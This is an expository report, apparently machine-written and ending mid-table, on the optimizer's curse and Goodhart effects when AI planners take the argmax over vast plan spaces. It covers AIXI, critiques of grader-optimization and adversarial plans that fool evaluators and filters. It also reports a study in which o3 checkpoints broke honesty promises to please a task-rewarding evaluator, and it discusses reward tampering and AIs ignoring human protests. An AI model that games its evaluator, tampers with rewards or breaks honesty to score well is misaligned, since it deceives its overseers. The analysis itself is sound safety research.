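# The optimizer's curse in argmax planning over plans that cannot be specified in advance

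## Planner, evaluator and plan space

In planning by scored search, a system generates possible courses of action, scores each one by how good it is, and carries out the one with the highest score. Chess programs, route finders and many designs for more general artificial intelligence work roughly this way. The method has a known weakness called the optimizer's curse, which is that the option with the highest score tends to be worth less than its score, even when each score is unbiased on its own. For somebody choosing among three hotels, the shortfall is usually small. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their designers intend, disagree about how large it becomes when a machine searches an immense number of plans for acting in the real world, and about whether good engineering can contain it.

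A *plan* is a sequence of actions that an agent could carry out. The *plan space* P is the set of all plans the planner can consider, and the *planner* is the part of the system that proposes and selects plans. The *evaluator* is whatever scores each plan, such as a rule written in code, a neural network trained on human ratings, a person or a committee. The *true value* of a plan is how well it fulfils the designers' intentions. If E(p) is the score of plan p and V(p) is its true value, the evaluator's error on that plan is E(p) − V(p). Designers need an evaluator because they cannot observe V(p) before the plan is carried out.

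*Argmax* means choosing the option with the highest score out of all options. The planner's choice p* is then

p* = argmax over p in P of E(p).

The maximum is the highest score, and the argmax is the plan that has it. If several plans tie, the planner needs another rule to pick one. The formula does not include the true value V, so V affects the choice only to the extent that the evaluator tracks it, and the evaluator has to track it on whichever plan scores highest.

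### The flower robot

Suppose a designer wants a garden robot to pick five flowers. The robot acts for 100 steps, and at each step it has 10 possible actions: move in one of four directions, turn the camera, lower the arm, raise it, close the gripper, open it, or wait. A plan is a sequence of 100 actions, so the plan space contains 10^100 plans. This is about 2^332, so it takes about 332 yes-or-no answers to single out one plan.

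Each plan fits on two lines, and a designer might write out a few dozen by hand in an afternoon, but there are far too many to list them all. A machine that had scored a billion billion plans every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than one in 10^64 of them. The number of plans also grows exponentially with their length. Adding one step multiplies it by ten, and doubling the steps from 100 to 200 squares it.

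Suppose the evaluator is a program that simulates carrying out the plan in the garden and estimates the probability that five flowers end up in the basket. This evaluator is sensible, but it can be wrong in several ways. The simulation may misjudge how stems break. The part that recognises flowers may count a scrap of coloured paper as a flower. The designer may also have assumed that the flowers would come from her own garden, not her neighbour's, without writing this into the program. An *adversarial plan* is one that scores high because it exploits such an error, not because it is good.

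There are 10^100 possible plans if the robot fixes all its actions at the start. A robot that adapts to what it observes needs a rule that specifies an action for every history of observations. With only two possible observations after each action, there are 10^(2^100 − 1) such rules. Even the fixed plans are far too many for anyone to inspect.

### Brute-force plan search and AIXI

The most direct way to take an argmax is brute-force plan search, which generates every plan in the space, predicts the consequences of each, scores all the plans, and returns the one with the highest score. No machine could do this for the flower robot. Theorists still use it as an idealisation of agency, much as physicists use a frictionless plane, because it removes the question of which plans an agent happens to think of.

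Considering one more plan never lowers the highest score, but it can lower the true value of the plan chosen, even if the check takes no extra computing time. One argument for always searching more is that the planner can ignore the new plan if it is worse than the best so far and gain if it is better. This assumes that the evaluator scores the new plan accurately. Suppose a robot has two plans with accurate scores of 0.8 and 0.7, and then considers a third with a score of 0.95 and a true value of 0.1. The score of the chosen plan rises from 0.8 to 0.95, and its true value drops from 0.8 to 0.1.

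The standard formal case of brute-force plan search is AIXI, a mathematical definition of an agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent receives numerical rewards and acts to collect more of them. According to Schmidhuber (2007), in *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI*, AIXI looks for the action sequence with the highest predicted reward up to some horizon, takes the first action, and starts again with the new data.

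The full definition fits on one line, as Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, showed. AIXI lives for m cycles. In cycle k it takes an action aₖ and then receives an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ. Its choice is

aₖ = argmax over aₖ of Σ over oₖrₖ … max over aₘ of Σ over oₘrₘ of [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ over q of 2^(−ℓ(q)).

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each q is a computer program that could be the agent's environment because, given the actions, it outputs exactly the observations and rewards in question. Its weight is 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is its length in bits, so a program that is ten bits shorter counts 1,024 times as much. AIXI learns by dropping every program that its experience contradicts. The square bracket holds the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life. The alternating sums and maxima average over what the environment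 might do and pick the best action for each case, at each step until the last cycle. This is an expectimax search, and Hutter describes AIXI as running one through its entire life. Because the maxima come after the observations, AIXI in effect chooses among the adaptive rules of the previous section, not just among fixed sequences.

AIXI is a definition and cannot be run as a program. For a finite lifetime it is only what Hutter calls limit-computable, which means that an algorithm can output guesses that eventually settle on the right action but gives no sign when they have settled. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) proves that no algorithm can find even an approximately optimal policy for AIXI. It also gives a limit-computable version that comes within any chosen margin of the optimum over an infinite horizon.

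The idealisation is still in use. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report co-written by Hutter, treat AIXI as the best understood formal limit of machine intelligence. It achieves the highest expected reward on average over all computable environments, with simpler environments weighted more heavily, though not the highest in each one. They note that AIXI is incomputable, so it lies outside the class of environments it can represent and cannot model itself as part of the world. A 2025 extension of the theory addresses this gap. They also acknowledge that the theory does not drive most current AI development. They suggest that one could approach the ideal by training a very large predictor and adding explicit search and planning, but how far today's AI agents do this is an open question.

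So a designer can learn little about any particular machine from AIXI. It is useful here because it isolates the assumption that the reward, which plays the part of the score, matches what people intended. The optimality results concern reward and do not establish that match.

### Two designs under criticism

The rest of this report examines an argument from two 2022 essays. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, wrote the first, *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, with Garrett Baker. After finding that many readers had missed its points, he tried to explain them again in *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans*. Turner calls the planner an "actor" and the evaluator a "grader". His usual example is an AI that is supposed to make diamonds.

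The essays criticize *grader-optimization*, a design in which the agent tries mainly or only to make the evaluator's output high. Designers arrive at it by building the best evaluator they can and then training an agent to look for plans that the evaluator rates as highly as possible. If both steps succeed, Turner and Baker argue, the agent's goal is a high rating, and flowers matter to it only because plans with flowers in them often get high ratings.

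The other design fixes a utility function, a formula that assigns a number to every outcome or plan, and takes the argmax over all possible plans. The emphasis is on the range of the search. The formula may refer directly to flowers rather than to anyone's opinion, but the designer has to get it right on all 10^100 plans, including the strangest. In practice the two designs overlap, since a utility function over action sequences is itself an evaluator. They can still differ, because an agent that aims only at a high score might consider a few hundred plans and never come near a full argmax.

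Turner clarified several times that using scores to help with planning is not grader-optimization. A man who thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds the most fun has used an internal evaluator, but his goal is the day out. He would be a grader-optimizer if his only goal were to find and carry out the plan he would rate as the most fun. By the same test, an AI that optimizes for what humanity would say about each possible history of the universe is a grader-optimizer, and an AI that has human values is not. Turner proposes giving the agent the goal itself instead of the evaluation, though whether that avoids the difficulty is a separate question.

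The definition depends on the agent's goal, so a designer cannot always tell from the agent's behavior whether it applies. A robot whose goal is flowers and a robot whose goal is a high flower score will walk to the same flower bed as long as the evaluator accurately scores the plans they consider.

### Training signals and tampering

Grader-optimization is different from ordinary training, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose an engineer gives the flower robot a reward of +1 whenever it picks a flower, and a learning algorithm uses these rewards to adjust the robot's internal parameters. The rewards have shaped the robot, but it may not aim for high rewards, or even represent rewards at all. Turner's criticism is about how the trained agent chooses its plans, not about the use of rewards in training.

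The line is clear in concept, but training can move a system across it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study from Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) likewise hold that a model can consistently earn high reward without representing reward. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its evaluator and lets its beliefs about what the evaluator rewards guide its behaviour. To measure this, they train two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents, one implying that the evaluator rewards a certain behaviour and the other that it rewards the opposite. They then give both copies the same task and use the difference in behaviour to measure how much those beliefs affect it.

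They applied the test to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run for capabilities, with no safety training. In one task the model had to choose between keeping an explicit promise of honesty and breaking it to finish the job. An early checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time when the documents described an evaluator that rewards finished tasks, and 24% of the time when the evaluator rewards honesty. Late in the run the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Across 14 coding evaluations the models also sided with the evaluator more as training went on, though the strength of the trend varied between evaluations.

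This is good evidence that a model can come to act on a score used for training, but it doesn't show grader-optimization in Turner's sense. Højmark and colleagues measure the extent to which models do this on a particular set of tasks. Their definition also covers a model that pleases its evaluator to reach some further goal, whereas Turner means an agent whose main or only aim is the score.

Physical tampering is a separate problem. If a counter in the basket sends the flower robot its reward, the robot might get more reward by breaking the counter than by picking flowers. AIXI's rewards also come from outside, and Hutter lists manipulating or threatening the teacher among the behaviours that researchers should examine before they release such a robot. He thought AIXI was unlikely to hack its own reward system because he expected the long-term reward to be small.

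Turner and Baker's argument does not depend on any of this. Their evaluator scores a plan during planning, before the robot has moved, and it need not exist as a physical object. It could be the rating Albert Einstein would give the plan after thinking about it for a while. The difficulty remains even if designers remove the motive for tampering, which they can do by having the robot judge every imagined future with its current evaluator. A future with a broken counter then earns no extra points, but a plan that fills the basket with coloured paper still scores as well as before.

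Turner stated his claim most carefully in reply to an objection. A correspondent had pointed out that argmax is harmless if the evaluator gives 1 to one exact plan and 0 to every other plan. Turner accepted this for any whitelist, an explicit list of approved plans written before the search starts, and restricted his claim to plans that the designers could not have specified themselves. The central question is whether a designer can build a planner that takes the argmax over a large space of real plans and returns one that does what the designer wanted but that the designer could not have written down. If so, what has to be true of the evaluator and the search?

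## Estimating how far the winning plan is overrated

The optimizer's curse applies even when an evaluator's only flaw is random error, the mildest flaw it can have. Random errors make some plans' scores too high and others too low, but they average zero and are unrelated to how good the plans are. A designer can use the number of plans and the distribution of the errors to estimate how far the winning plan's score exceeds its true value. The same calculation gives a first answer to whether a larger search makes things better or worse.

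### Why the highest score is too high

In *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), Smith and Winkler named the effect and proved it for decision analysis, which ranks options by their estimated value. They assumed that the estimates are unbiased, which for plans means that E(p) equals V(p) on average, whatever the true values are. A committee with changing members would be unbiased if its ratings of any one plan averaged to the plan's true value. A program that always gives the same plan the same score has fixed errors, so the average is over the errors that the designer considers possible.

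The proof is short. Let p* be the plan with the highest score and b the plan with the highest true value, which the designer cannot identify. Then

E(p*) − V(p*) ≥ E(p*) − V(b) ≥ E(b) − V(b).

The first inequality holds because b is worth at least as much as p*, and the second because p* scores at least as high as b. Nobody picked b for its score, so the error on b averages zero, and the error on p* averages zero or more. It averages more than zero if there is any chance that another plan outscores b. Smith and Winkler call the average error on p* the expected disappointment.

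In the simplest example in "The Optimizer's Curse", three options all have a true value of zero. The errors in their scores are independent and normally distributed (they follow a bell curve), with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Each score is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so someone who takes it at face value will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. The expected disappointment is 0.56 with two options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. These figures are multiples of the standard deviation, so if the errors have a standard deviation of 20 points, the best of three equal options looks 17 points better than it is, on average.

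The disappointment is smaller when the options differ in true value, because the option with the highest estimate is then more often the best one. Smith and Winkler's 2006 paper understated how much disappointment remains, because of a simulation error that they corrected in 2007. For three options with true values of −1, 0 and 1, the correction raised the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54. With true values two units apart, the figure rose from 0.05 to 0.21. The original probabilities of picking the best option, 73% at one unit apart and 92% at two, were correct. So an evaluator that usually identifies the best of three plans can still overrate its choice by half a standard deviation.

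Errors that plans share do less damage. If the garden simulator overestimates every plan by the same amount, the ranking stays the same. Smith and Winkler show that two equal options with perfectly correlated errors cause no disappointment on average. If all the options are equally good and every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the disappointment is about 71% of its value for independent errors. Many plans in the robot's plan space differ by a single action, so their errors are probably far from independent. If so, calculations that assume independence overstate the problem.

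### Growth with the number of plans

The highest of n scores is below x exactly when all n scores are below x. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) uses this fact to derive the exact distribution of the highest score. If the scores are independent and each has probability F(x) of being below x, the probability that the highest is below x is F(x)^n. For example, a single normal error has a 97.7% chance of being less than two standard deviations too high. The chance that 100 independent errors all stay below that level is 0.977^100, or about 10%.

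For large n there is a simple rule of thumb. The chance that a normal error exceeds x standard deviations falls roughly as e^(−x²/2). The largest of n errors should lie near the point where this chance equals 1/n, because on average about one plan lies beyond it. Solving e^(−x²/2) = 1/n gives

x = √(2 ln n).

The rule's estimates are slightly high. It gives 3.0 for 100 plans and 5.3 for a million, where the exact averages are 2.5 and 4.9. For the flower robot's 10^100 plans, it gives 21.5, where the exact average is about 21.3. If the errors are normal with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, the average never exceeds the rule's estimate, even if the errors are correlated.

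The overrating grows very slowly with the number of plans. Going from a million plans to 10^100 multiplies it by a little over four. Doubling the length of the robot's plans from 100 steps to 200 raises it from 21 standard deviations to 30. Whether this much overrating is tolerable depends on the size of a standard deviation. If the designer wants five flowers in the basket, and the evaluator's prediction errors have a standard deviation of one flower, a search of all 100-step plans will find one whose predicted flower count is about 21 too high.

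The figure of 21 is doubtful for two reasons. First, the robot's evaluator in the previous section gives a probability, which cannot exceed 1, so its errors have an upper limit, whereas normally distributed errors do not. Second, nobody can check the shape of the distribution that far out. If the errors are normal, a designer who tests an evaluator on a million plans will see errors of up to about five standard deviations. Beyond that she has to extrapolate, and the estimate depends heavily on how she does it.

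### Plans that differ in true value

The example shows the curse at its worst, because search cannot gain anything when all plans are equally good. Suppose instead that true values follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and that the errors have the same spread and are independent of the values. Scores then have a variance of 1 + 1 = 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The best of a million plans scores 4.86 × 1.41, or about 6.9. Half of the variance in scores comes from true value, so on average the winning plan is worth half its score, or about 3.4.

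| Plans searched | Winner's overrating if all plans are equally good | Winner's score if true values vary | Winner's true value if true values vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| 10^100 | 21.3 | 30.1 | 15.1 |

Searching more plans increases both the winning plan's true value and how far it is overrated. A perfect evaluator would have found a plan worth 4.9 among the million, so the errors lower the winner's true value by about 1.4, but it is still far better than a random plan, which is worth zero on average. Even if the errors are three times as spread out as the true values, the highest-scoring of a million plans scores 15.4 and is worth 1.5. Thomas and Kwa (2023) also argue in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* that, with normal distributions, selecting harder on a noisy score is inefficient but every extra unit of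 score still brings some extra value.

So a large gap between score and value does not mean that the planner chose badly. In a blog post also titled *The optimizer's curse*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) stresses that the curse is in the over-optimistic estimate of the chosen option, and that the choice itself may be the best possible given the available information.

This defence of searching depends on the errors being equally large for all plans. Suppose the robot knows one familiar plan that is worth 2 and that the evaluator scores exactly. It also considers exotic plans that are all worth 0, which the evaluator scores with normal errors of standard deviation 1. With ten exotic plans, their highest score averages 1.5, so the robot usually keeps to the familiar plan. With a million, their highest score averages 4.9, so the robot practically always picks one of them and gets 0 instead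 of 2. *Visual demonstration of Optimizer's curse* describes a similar result in a simulation where part of the search space was noisier than the rest. The average value obtained fell as the search grew, eventually below that of a random choice.

### Shrinking scores towards a prior

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each score as evidence about a plan instead of as the plan's value. The designer starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution for the true values before any scoring, and uses Bayes' rule to combine it with the score. The planner then ranks plans by the resulting average, the *posterior mean*. Smith and Winkler describe the method as "disciplined skepticism". If values and errors are both normal, the posterior mean is

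m + [s² / (s² + r²)] · (E(p) − m),

where m is the prior mean, s is the standard deviation of the true values and r is that of the errors. The formula pulls, or shrinks, every score towards m, and it shrinks noisy scores the most. With m = 0 and s = r = 1, the score of 6.9 in the table becomes 3.4, which is what the plan is worth on average.

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short argument for why this works. A plan's posterior mean is by definition its average true value given the scores. This holds for every plan, including whichever one the planner selects after seeing the scores, so the average disappointment is zero. Picking the plan with the highest posterior mean also does at least as well on average as any other way of choosing from the same scores.

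If all plans have the same prior and equally noisy scores, shrinking the scores leaves their order unchanged, so the planner makes the same choice and only its forecast improves. The choice can change when some scores are noisier than others. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011) introduced shrinking to many people in AI alignment, and one of its readers illustrated this case with boxes of gold coins. The first box is labeled 50, and its label is exact. The labels on nine other boxes are each off by the difference between two large dice rolls, and the highest of them is 60. All nine hold 45 coins, so someone who picks the box with the highest label gets five fewer coins than the first box holds. Someone who allows for the noise, and has a reasonable idea of how many coins such boxes hold, takes the first box.

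Finding the right prior is difficult, as Ben-Haim and several of Muehlhauser's readers objected. Zero disappointment is guaranteed only if the prior matches the actual distribution of true values. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* points out that people's priors are generally too wide because they reflect ignorance, so some of the bias remains. Suppose the designer thinks true values have a standard deviation of 2 when it is really 1. She keeps 80% of each score when she should keep 50%. For the best of a million plans, she then forecasts 5.5 and gets 3.4. For the best of 10^100, she forecasts 24 and gets 15.

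Shrinking estimates toward the wrong mean can be worse than leaving them uncorrected. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) tests shrinkage in simulations of repeated experiments. When the prior is right, no method is expected to do better than ordinary shrinkage. As the true effects move away from the assumed mean, ordinary shrinkage gets worse, while taking the estimates at face value gets better. The paper's method, which combines two kinds of shrinkage, does better than taking the estimates at face value throughout the range tested, but does worse than ordinary shrinkage when the assumed mean is nearly right.

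A mistaken prior that does little harm in a small search can also lead to a bad choice in a wide one. Suppose the designer of the robot with one familiar plan worth 2 and many exotic plans worth 0 wrongly believes that the exotic plans vary in value with a standard deviation of 1. Her formula then halves their scores. With ten exotic plans, the best shrunken score averages about 0.8, and the robot nearly always picks the familiar plan. With a million, it averages 2.4, and the robot again takes a plan worth nothing.

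Alignment researchers have drawn a similar lesson. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), Abram Demski withdrew his earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning prevents the kind of failure that comes from selecting on a noisy measure. The *AISC team report* (2023), from a project on less aggressive forms of optimization, gives a practical reason to doubt the claim. The actions that look best are usually far from those the designers have data on, so the agent has to rely on its prior in cases where they could not check it.

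A designer can also do without a prior by choosing the plan with one set of scores and forecasting its value from a second set whose errors are independent of those in the first. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* proves that the average disappointment is then zero. The drawback is that less of the evidence goes into the choice. For an existing planner, this is probably the most direct way to estimate how much it overrates its winners, as long as the errors are in fact independent.

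The second score does not help if it repeats the first score's mistake. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model predicts the effects of different treatments. The model is accurate, stable and calibrated, the data come from random assignment, and the analyst holds back part of the data to check the result. In one version, the best treatment has a true value of 10, but the analyst follows the model and chooses another with a predicted value of 9.5 and a true value of 0. The model has the wrong form, and choosing the treatment with the highest prediction leads to a region where the model is much less accurate than on the original data. The error there is systematic, so splitting the data cannot remove it.

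### Heavy-tailed errors

Even independent errors with a mean of zero can make a search fail if their distribution has a *heavy tail*, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Incomes and financial returns have heavy tails, unlike normally distributed quantities.

Thomas and Kwa write a plan's score as V + X, its true value plus an error, and ask how good the plans with scores above some threshold t are on average as t rises without limit. The proof in their technical appendix, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* (2023), makes these assumptions:

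- V and X are independent, and V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential. If X₁ and X₂ are independent errors, P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X₁ > x) approaches 2 as x grows. Roughly, when two errors add up to something huge, one of them is huge on its own.
- The tail of V is lighter than the tail of X by more than a linear factor: for some p > 1, t^p · P(V > t) / P(X > t) goes to zero.

Under these conditions, the average true value of the selected plans approaches the average over all plans, which is what the planner would get on average by picking at random. Thomas and Kwa call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

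For example, suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x³ for every x above 1, and subtract a constant so that the errors average zero. Their standard deviation is about 0.87, less than that of the normal errors in the table. A plan worth 3 is then only about 10% more likely to score above 100 than a plan worth 0, so the designer learns almost nothing about a plan's value from such a high score. With normal errors of standard deviation 1, a plan worth 3 is about 25 million times as likely to score above 7 as a plan worth 0.

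The largest of these heavy-tailed errors is typically about 100 among a million plans and about 2 × 10^33 among 10^100 plans. If true values are again normal with a standard deviation of 1, the winner among a million plans is worth about 0.04, compared with 3.4 when the errors were normal. A little selection still helps. Thomas and Kwa describe how the average value first rises and then falls back as the threshold increases, so a designer who had tried only small searches could easily conclude that bigger ones would be better still.

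By contrast, they also prove that if the error's tail falls faster than any exponential, as a normal tail does, and true values have a finite mean but no upper limit, the average true value of the selected plans grows without limit as the threshold rises. This holds even if the true values are heavy-tailed. If both tails are heavy, the outcome depends on which is heavier, so a planner with heavy-tailed errors can still do very well if excellent plans are more common than enormous mistakes.

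### Errors that depend on the plan's value

The weakest assumption in these results is that a plan's value is independent of the error in estimating it. Thomas and Kwa themselves doubt that this holds for real plans. A more complicated plan tends to have larger effects and to be harder to judge, so its value and its error are both likely to be further from average. There are exceptions, such as formal mathematical proofs, which can be excellent and still easy to check.

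If the evaluator's error is independent of a plan's true value, selecting for a high score never gives a worse average result than choosing at random. Otherwise, selection can do worse than chance even if the evaluator is unbiased at every level of true value. Thomas and Kwa construct an example in which the worst plans have the largest errors, so the highest scores go mostly to terrible plans. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, find that the average true value can fall without limit even when the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of true value.

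Light tails do not remove the problem. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give an example where true values are normal with a standard deviation of 1. Plans worth between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a variance of 4, and all other plans have no error. The highest scores then come almost entirely from plans in that middle range. The paper puts the average value of the selected plans at 0 in the limit. It should be 1, because plans at the top of the range need a slightly smaller error to reach a given score, but in either case the gains from further search eventually disappear. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, report that dependence between goal and error does not change the nature of the effect when both are light-tailed. That result cannot guarantee continued gains, since both distributions in the example are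 light-tailed.

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in reward models, neural networks that predict human ratings and score chatbots' output during training. They had a medium-sized reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, score 16,000 texts written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat, and the scores were roughly normally distributed. The results for 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that language models process) were ambiguous. They then searched for high-scoring text with an optimization method. The best text they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chatbot's own output, and the probability of the chatbot writing it was about 10^−582.

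This is some evidence that the errors have light tails, but Kwa and colleagues measured only the scores and inferred the shape of the errors from them. They could try only a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. Light-tailed errors that are independent of value also would not explain why Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that optimizing hard against small reward models makes the results worse by the true objective. Kwa and colleagues prefer the explanation that error and value are dependent, because text that gets an inflated score may also have features that people dislike.

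So random noise alone does not show that argmax planning must fail. With independent, light-tailed errors of equal size, the best of 10^100 plans is worth about half its score and is still much better than the best of a million. Turner and Baker's argument depends on there being adversarial plans and on the search finding them.

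## Finding out whether the search reaches adversarial plans

The averages for random error describe an evaluator whose mistakes could fall on any plan, but a finished evaluator's mistakes are fixed. Argmax picks the plan with the highest score, so if one adversarial plan scores higher than every good plan, the planner will not pick a good plan, no matter how rare the adversarial plan is or how accurately the evaluator scores everything else.

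Suppose the flower robot's evaluator wrongly gives a score of 1 to one worthless plan in every 10^12 and scores all other plans correctly. Its average error is 10^-12, far less than an engineer would normally notice. Stems sometimes break, so even the best plan has only a 98% chance of success and correctly scores 0.98. A robot that searches every plan will therefore pick a worthless one.

### One plan in a trillion

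A robot that searches only part of the space may never come across such a plan. If it draws n plans at random, the chance that at least one of them is adversarial is

1 − (1 − 10^−12)^n ≈ 1 − e^(−n/10^12).

| Plans considered | Chance of meeting an adversarial plan |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5 in 10^12 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a million |
| 10^12 | 63% |
| 10^13 | 99.995% |
| All 10^100 | Certain, since the space contains 10^88 of them |

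By the same numbers, a designer who tests the evaluator on a million random plans has a one-in-a-million chance of noticing the flaw, and she would need about three trillion tests for a 95% chance. An evaluator can therefore pass every test and work well with a small planner, then fail completely with an exhaustive one.

Real planners seldom draw plans at random. Many start from one plan, change an action or two, and keep the changes that raise the score. Such a search can reach plans that random drawing would never produce, just as Kwa and colleagues' search found text that the chatbot would practically never have written. But a planner that makes small changes to plans written by gardeners may never come near an adversarial plan. The important quantity is how often the planner's own method of generating candidates produces adversarial plans. Designs such as quantilizers, which choose at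 random among the better candidates, depend on this frequency.

Rarity also matters when good and bad plans tie for the top score. Turner and Baker consider an evaluator whose scores cannot exceed 1. They accept that some good plans might score 1, but they expect many bad plans to do so too. If 10^90 good plans and 10^88 adversarial ones all score 1, and the planner breaks ties at random, it picks an adversarial plan about 1% of the time. A cap on scores therefore helps only if the good plans that reach it greatly outnumber the bad ones.

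### Three ways to score diamonds

So far the adversarial plans are an assumption. Turner and Baker argue that for any simple evaluation procedure someone could write down, there is probably a plan that tricks it. They illustrate this with three evaluators for an AI meant to make diamonds.

In the first, people with enhanced abilities spend 5,000 years thinking about how many diamonds a plan would produce over the next century, and the number they write down is the plan's score. But they have to study the plan to score it, so it can affect them. Turner and Baker argue that there are so many possible sequences of commands that one of them impairs the minds of everyone who studies it, so that they stop early and write down a huge number.

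One reader, commenting under *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, proposed a more careful evaluator. It would spend the first 4,999 years improving itself and its AI helpers, and if it could not safely judge a plan, it would return an error code without looking at it. Turner replied that the evaluator gets hacked unless the procedure is a perfectly robust function from plans to scores. His argument doesn't require perfect robustness, because the evaluator can misjudge any number of plans as long as no bad plan scores higher than the best good one, and an error code keeps a plan from scoring high. The reader's proposal is difficult to carry out because somebody has to decide which plans are safe to look at before looking at them.

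In the second evaluator, a program predicts the state of the world 100 years after the plan starts, and a simple formula counts the diamond in it. Turner and Baker see three weaknesses:

- It may be cheaper to have a lot of diamonds on that one date than to make diamonds that last.
- The prediction may be wrong, and a search through all plans favours those for which it is wrong in the right direction.
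- The formula probably defines diamond incorrectly, so something else gets the highest count.

The third evaluator uses a learned concept of diamond that resembles a person's. The AI predicts the future in terms of this concept and scores a plan by how strongly it responds to the diamonds it expects. The highest-scoring plan is the one expected to produce the object that triggers the strongest response, and that object need not be a diamond. Neural networks have a well-known weakness of this kind to adversarial examples, which are inputs optimized to make the network give a wrong answer.

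Turner and Baker do not construct any of these plans. The second evaluator's weaknesses are the easiest to accept, because incomplete formulas and inaccurate simulations are ordinary engineering problems. The first case has the least support. Persuasive nonsense does fool people, but it is a much stronger claim that some sequence of commands would defeat a panel of careful people with thousands of years to prepare.

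### Filtering out suspicious plans

One possible fix is an alarm that gives the lowest possible score to any plan that looks suspicious, such as one that begins by programming another powerful AI. Turner and Baker argue that adding this alarm is equivalent to specifying the utility function adequately for all possible plans.

They are right that the filter does not escape the problem. Let F be the set of plans that pass. The evaluator and the filter together form a new evaluator:

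E′(p) = E(p) if p is in F, and the lowest possible score otherwise.

The planner takes the argmax of E′ over the same space, and it picks a bad plan if any bad plan in F outscores every good one there. With 10^88 adversarial plans in the space, a filter that misses one in a billion lets through 10^79 of them. Ten such filters with independent errors would leave an expected 0.01 adversarial plans, which would be good enough. But filters built by the same people from similar data probably share blind spots, so their errors wouldn't be independent.

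However, a filter can do its job without being a correct evaluator. It can reject almost every good plan, as long as at least one gets through, and it does not have to rank the good plans or catch bad plans that score low anyway. A filter that rejects everything except five plans the designer has checked is complete in this sense, though it contains no general account of what makes a plan good. The reply therefore works against a filter meant to leave most of the plan space open, including good plans nobody has thought of.

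Even an imperfect filter helps a limited search a great deal. Among 10^12 random plans, a filter that misses one adversarial plan in a thousand lowers the chance of letting one through from 63% to about 0.1%, assuming the search is not working against the filter. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from FAR AI, argues that an AI system is more likely to exploit another system that helps to train or check it if it has an incentive to, for instance because the helper's output is its training signal, and less likely if its goal is largely independent of that output. A planner that maximizes E′ has this incentive, because passing the filter is part of getting a high score.

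### Goodhart's curse

Eliezer Yudkowsky combined the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law and called the result *Goodhart's curse*. It holds that a powerful agent optimizing a proxy for what people value will in effect seek out cases where the proxy overstates that value, even if the agent doesn't intend to.

One of Yudkowsky's examples has ten options. Five are worth $10 each, and their estimates have normal errors with a standard deviation of $2. The other five are worth −$20 each, and their estimates have errors with a standard deviation of $100. Every estimate is unbiased. The highest estimate averages about $12 among the $10 options and about $96 among the −$20 options. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimate takes a −$20 option about 90% of the time and loses $17 on average, compared with $5 for someone who chooses at random.

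The errors in this example are random, and the remedy is to shrink the noisy estimates. Yudkowsky is more concerned about an error in the definition of the goal, which further learning does not correct. Suppose designers define human values by a formula that refers to people's brains. A young AI is unsure what the formula implies, so it treats people's protests as evidence. Later it scans a brain and works out that the formula assigns its highest value to feeding people heroin. From then on it ignores protests, because they carry no new information about the formula. The AI's estimate of the formula has become accurate through learning, but the formula still differs from what the designers wanted by as much as before.

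Yudkowsky acknowledged that nobody had yet convincingly stated the exact conditions under which the curse applies. He noted that it does little harm when the measure and the goal are jointly normal and positively correlated, like the scores and true values in the previous section. He also noticed an asymmetry. An AI that maximized smiles might fill the world with microscopic smiley faces that contain no happiness, whereas an AI that maximized happiness would still produce more smiles than usual.

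In a reply titled *On "Conditions for Goodhart's curse"*, Mind (2017) suggested that the curse generally occurs under the conditions in which adversarial examples exist. In those conditions, the goal depends on high-level features of the world, such as whether something is a flower, and a neural network estimates those features. The input has so many dimensions that a search can adjust it until the estimate is very high. In the joint normal case there are no such features to manipulate. Mind added that plain noise can also cause trouble if the feature has an upper limit and the noise does not, because the most promising options are then the noisiest. Thomas and Kwa's later theorems settle part of the question for random errors that are independent of value, but they don't cover a search that adjusts its input to suit a particular network.

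### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimizing a measure can break its connection with the goal.

| Variant | What goes wrong | Example with the flower robot |
|---|---|---|
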